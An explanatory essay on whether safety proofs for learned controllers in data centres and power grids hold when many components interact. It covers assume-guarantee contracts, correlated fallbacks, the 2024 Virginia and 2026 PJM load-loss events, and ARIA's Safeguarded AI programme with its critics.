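The AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. But for a system that continues to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and documented them in the original assessment. A grid operator's supplier could therefore describe a retraining procedure once and then follow it. The Act does not specify which tests would show that the procedure keeps producing safe neural networks.

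## Do guarantees survive when many learned components run together?

An approval or a safety proof usually covers one component, but a data centre may use learned methods for scheduling, cooling, storage and network traffic at once. Each proof depends on assumptions about the component's surroundings, which include the other components. The whole system can therefore be unsafe even if every proof is correct.

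### Stable alone, unstable together

*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) gives an example with two conventional controllers. A company runs a website on two servers rented from a cloud provider. Its load balancer shifts traffic towards the less busy server once a minute. The provider also adjusts each processor once a minute, speeding up busy ones and slowing down idle ones to save power. Each controller is stable on its own, but together they overcorrect.

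Suppose that each controller on its own corrects 120% of any imbalance every minute. The fraction left after a minute is

one controller: 1 − 1.2 = −0.2
both controllers: 1 − 2.4 = −1.4

With one controller, an imbalance of 10 points becomes 2 points the other way and soon vanishes, but with both it grows to 14, then 20, then 27. In Ford's example, all the traffic eventually swings back and forth between the servers, which halves the capacity. Ford concedes that the example may be contrived and that testers might catch the problem. But cloud companies keep their control methods secret, so neither side could analyse the combination in advance.

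SIGOPS describes a similar conflict inside Linux. One policy merges identical blocks of memory to save space, while another is meant to keep data close to the processor that uses it. The first doesn't account for the second, so it may put a merged block far from the processor that uses it and slow the computer down. The LDOS team has trained some learned network controllers on a shared representation of their inputs so that they work better together, but this training does not prove that they will.

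### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can write down what each component needs from the others. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines an assume-guarantee contract as an assumption about a component's surroundings paired with a guarantee about its behaviour. A component meets the contract if the guarantee holds in all surroundings that satisfy the assumption. If the assumption fails, the component may do anything without breaking the contract.

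For example, a data centre has two halls whose servers give off 1,000 kilowatts of heat in total.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling controller in each hall | The hall's servers give off at most 600 kW | The air stays at or below 27°C |
| Learned scheduler | The jobs fit on the available servers | No server gets more work than it can run |

At first, each hall gives off 500 kW of heat. The scheduler then moves jobs into hall A so that it can switch off servers in hall B, so A now gives off 750 kW and B gives off 250 kW. No server is overloaded, so the scheduler's guarantee still holds. But hall A's heat output is now 150 kW above the range for which the cooling controller was proved safe.

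If the cooling removes at most 600 kW and the hall warms by 1°C for every 15,000 kJ of surplus heat, a heat load of 750 kW raises the temperature by 1°C every 100 seconds. Starting at 24°C, the hall passes 27°C after five minutes, even though both proofs are correct.

The solution is to add a limit of 600 kW per hall to the scheduler's guarantee. A checker can enforce this limit on every assignment, regardless of how the scheduler makes its decisions. The new guarantee must also assume that the total heat is at most 1,200 kW, because above that total no assignment can keep both halls within their limits. The software that accepts new jobs must therefore guarantee this assumption.

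Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for combining contracts. Engineers have to prove two things:

1. The components' guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply every component's assumption.
2. The components' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole system.

Engineers then don't have to analyse every combination of component states. They can also replace or retrain one component without repeating the other proofs, provided the new version meets the same contract.

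Contracts are harder to combine when each component depends on the other. Hot servers run their fans faster, which produces more heat. So the scheduler may be able to keep a hall's heat below 600 kW only if the air is below 27°C, while the cooling controller can keep the air below 27°C only if the heat is below 600 kW. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta call such circular reasoning harder than reasoning about a simple chain in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020). Incer and colleagues' software tool does not let users combine two contracts if each one's assumptions depend on the other component's outputs.

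One way out is to reason one step at a time, as Capucci and Myers do:

- If the air is at or below 27°C now, the servers give off at most 600 kW over the next minute.
- If the air is at or below 27°C now and the servers give off at most 600 kW over the next minute, the air is still at or below 27°C at the end of it.

A hall that starts cool therefore stays cool, by the same kind of argument that proves a Simplex design safe. Capucci and Myers extend their rule to stability proofs that use Lyapunov functions, but their work is purely theoretical, and they leave practical tools to future work.

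A contract that works for two components may not work for three. Suppose a contract limits each of the two controllers in Ford's example to correcting at most 90% of an imbalance. If both corrected at that limit, they would leave 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 of the imbalance, and the swings would die out. With a third controller doing the same, they would leave 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, and the swings would grow.

### When many fallbacks start at once

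If a component's assumptions fail during operation, its fallback may have to take over. Suppose each of five learned components spends 1% of its time in fallback. If the causes are independent, all five are in fallback together only one ten-billionth of the time. But a new kind of job could take all five outside their training data at once, and they might then be in fallback together as much as 1% of the time.

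The common cause may be hard to see. Ford imagines an application that keeps copies of its data with two storage companies for safety. Unknown to its owner, both companies rely on the same network provider, so one fault cuts off both copies.

Even a sound fallback may lack capacity. According to SIGOPS, public clouds keep so much equipment in reserve that they may use as little as 10% of it, and learned policies are meant to reduce this waste. But a fallback that is less efficient than the learned method may need some of that reserve. In the data centre, suppose that the learned controllers can handle 600 kW per hall and the older rules only 500 kW. With 450 kW in each hall, both methods cope. If the scheduler has filled each hall to 580 kW, they do not:

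| Cooling method | Heat it can remove | Heat from servers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in both halls | 1,200 kW | 1,160 kW | None |
| Fallback in one hall | 1,100 kW | 1,160 kW | 60 kW |
| Fallback in both halls | 1,000 kW | 1,160 kW | 160 kW |

If both halls fall back, each produces 80 kW more heat than it can remove and warms from 24°C to 27°C in about nine minutes. The operator could keep the total below 1,000 kW at all times, but would then gain no capacity from the learned controllers. The operator would give up less by guaranteeing that the scheduler can pause 160 kW of low-priority jobs within nine minutes.

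### The Virginia event

On 10 July 2024, many data centres in Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously. The event shows how separately designed safeguards can interact, although it involved conventional protection equipment rather than learned control.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that a device protecting a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a permanent fault. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried three times from each end to reconnect it. As a result, the voltage dropped sharply six times in 82 seconds, each time for no more than 66 milliseconds. The grid's own protection worked correctly each time.

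Data centres in the area moved about 1,500 megawatts of load to batteries and generators. Some had a control that counts voltage disturbances and, after three within a minute, typically transfers the whole site to backup power until a person switches it back. The first three voltage drops came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and stayed off for hours. Grid operators had not expected this. Voltage in the area rose to 7% above nominal and operators had to lower it, but the grid suffered no serious harm.

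Each safeguard did what its designers intended. The counters protected computers from an unreliable supply, and the reconnection attempts would have restored the line quickly if the fault had been temporary. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres, argues that no single setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites reacted alike. Copies of one neural network could also react alike, because they respond identically to the same input.

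A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load left its grid after a fault on one line. The loss of load raised the voltage, which triggered more fallbacks and caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave. The net drop was about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4% of PJM's total load. Operators brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes.

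Grid rules could serve as a contract between data centres and the grid. The US energy regulator FERC has ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for such loads by the end of 2026. PJM expects requirements for staying connected during disturbances to follow in 2027. Savalia also wants utilities to publish their reconnection sequences. Without them, data-centre engineers cannot know which disturbances their equipment has to withstand.

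### Faster than people can review

Any two components may conflict, and the number of pairs grows quickly as operators add components, from 10 pairs with five components to 190 with 20. AI also makes it much easier to add components. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but that the ability to check it has not kept pace.

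LeanPlan's agent took 70 minutes to write a planning heuristic and its proof. At that rate, an agent running around the clock would produce about 20 heuristics a day, enough to occupy 20 engineers if each review takes a day. Vulcan's restricted language rules out some faults automatically, but not harmful interactions between programs that are each valid.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to let computers do most of the checking. Their approach has three parts:

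- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, such as how heat builds up in a hall.
- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, such as air at or below 27°C.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

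The AI itself can remain a black box. People focus on reviewing the world model and the specification, and they can reuse both when the AI changes. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. An opaque learned simulator ranks low, a model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one proved consistent with the laws of physics ranks higher still.

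They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the AI meets its specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose each step lasts a minute and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is then 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proofs for limited periods, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down safely. Renewing the proof daily improves the yearly figure only if engineers also correct the model when it doesn't match new measurements.

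### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to build such tools is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme running from 2024 to late 2027 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to build AI "gatekeepers" that would verify the actions of powerful AI systems in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million reserved for that work to open-source tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, for which ARIA (2024) had planned £8.4 million. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead.

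There is good evidence that proofs can protect software. Ammann points to an earlier US programme in which formally verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But those proofs took a lot of human work, which ARIA hopes AI can reduce.

The first round of projects on physical systems is continuing to its planned end. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes one that studies how to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Many learned agents could share this task, but the team writes that the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting them. So far, the team lists a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within network limits, and a study of data centres that help stabilise the grid by limiting processor power. Neither is a certified controller on a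 working grid. Another project has modelled drug companies' supply chains.

Ammann still names energy dispatch, transport and water treatment as later targets. One goal is to certify a controller, its monitor and its backup as a single system, which would cover some of the interactions that separate proofs don't.

### Can anyone write an adequate model of the world?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine is useful only if the real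 machine matches the one in the proof, and confirming this would take continual inspection.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather have engineers study specific dangers directly, although he supports using AI to write verified software.

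*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the truth always lies within the range it allows. For example, engineers may know only that a hall warms by 1°C for every 10,000 to 20,000 kilojoules of surplus heat. A controller that is safe across that whole range is also safe at the true value of 15,000. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit.

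For infrastructure, this answer is fairly convincing about the physics. Dickson's hardest cases involve predicting what a new virus would do to a human body, and heat in a building is far simpler. Engineers also understand voltage well, but in the Virginia event grid operators did not know about the counters inside their customers' buildings. A proof that assumed data centres would stay connected would not have covered the event. A more cautious model could allow any data centre to disconnect at any moment, but operators would then have to pay for reserves that they rarely need. An adequate model therefore depends on both mathematics and companies' willingness to share their settings.

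The reply to the critics also relies on a monitor that switches to a backup when measurements depart from the model. If many controllers share the same model, one error in that model could switch them all to their backups at once, so the system would still need enough spare capacity to run on the backups.
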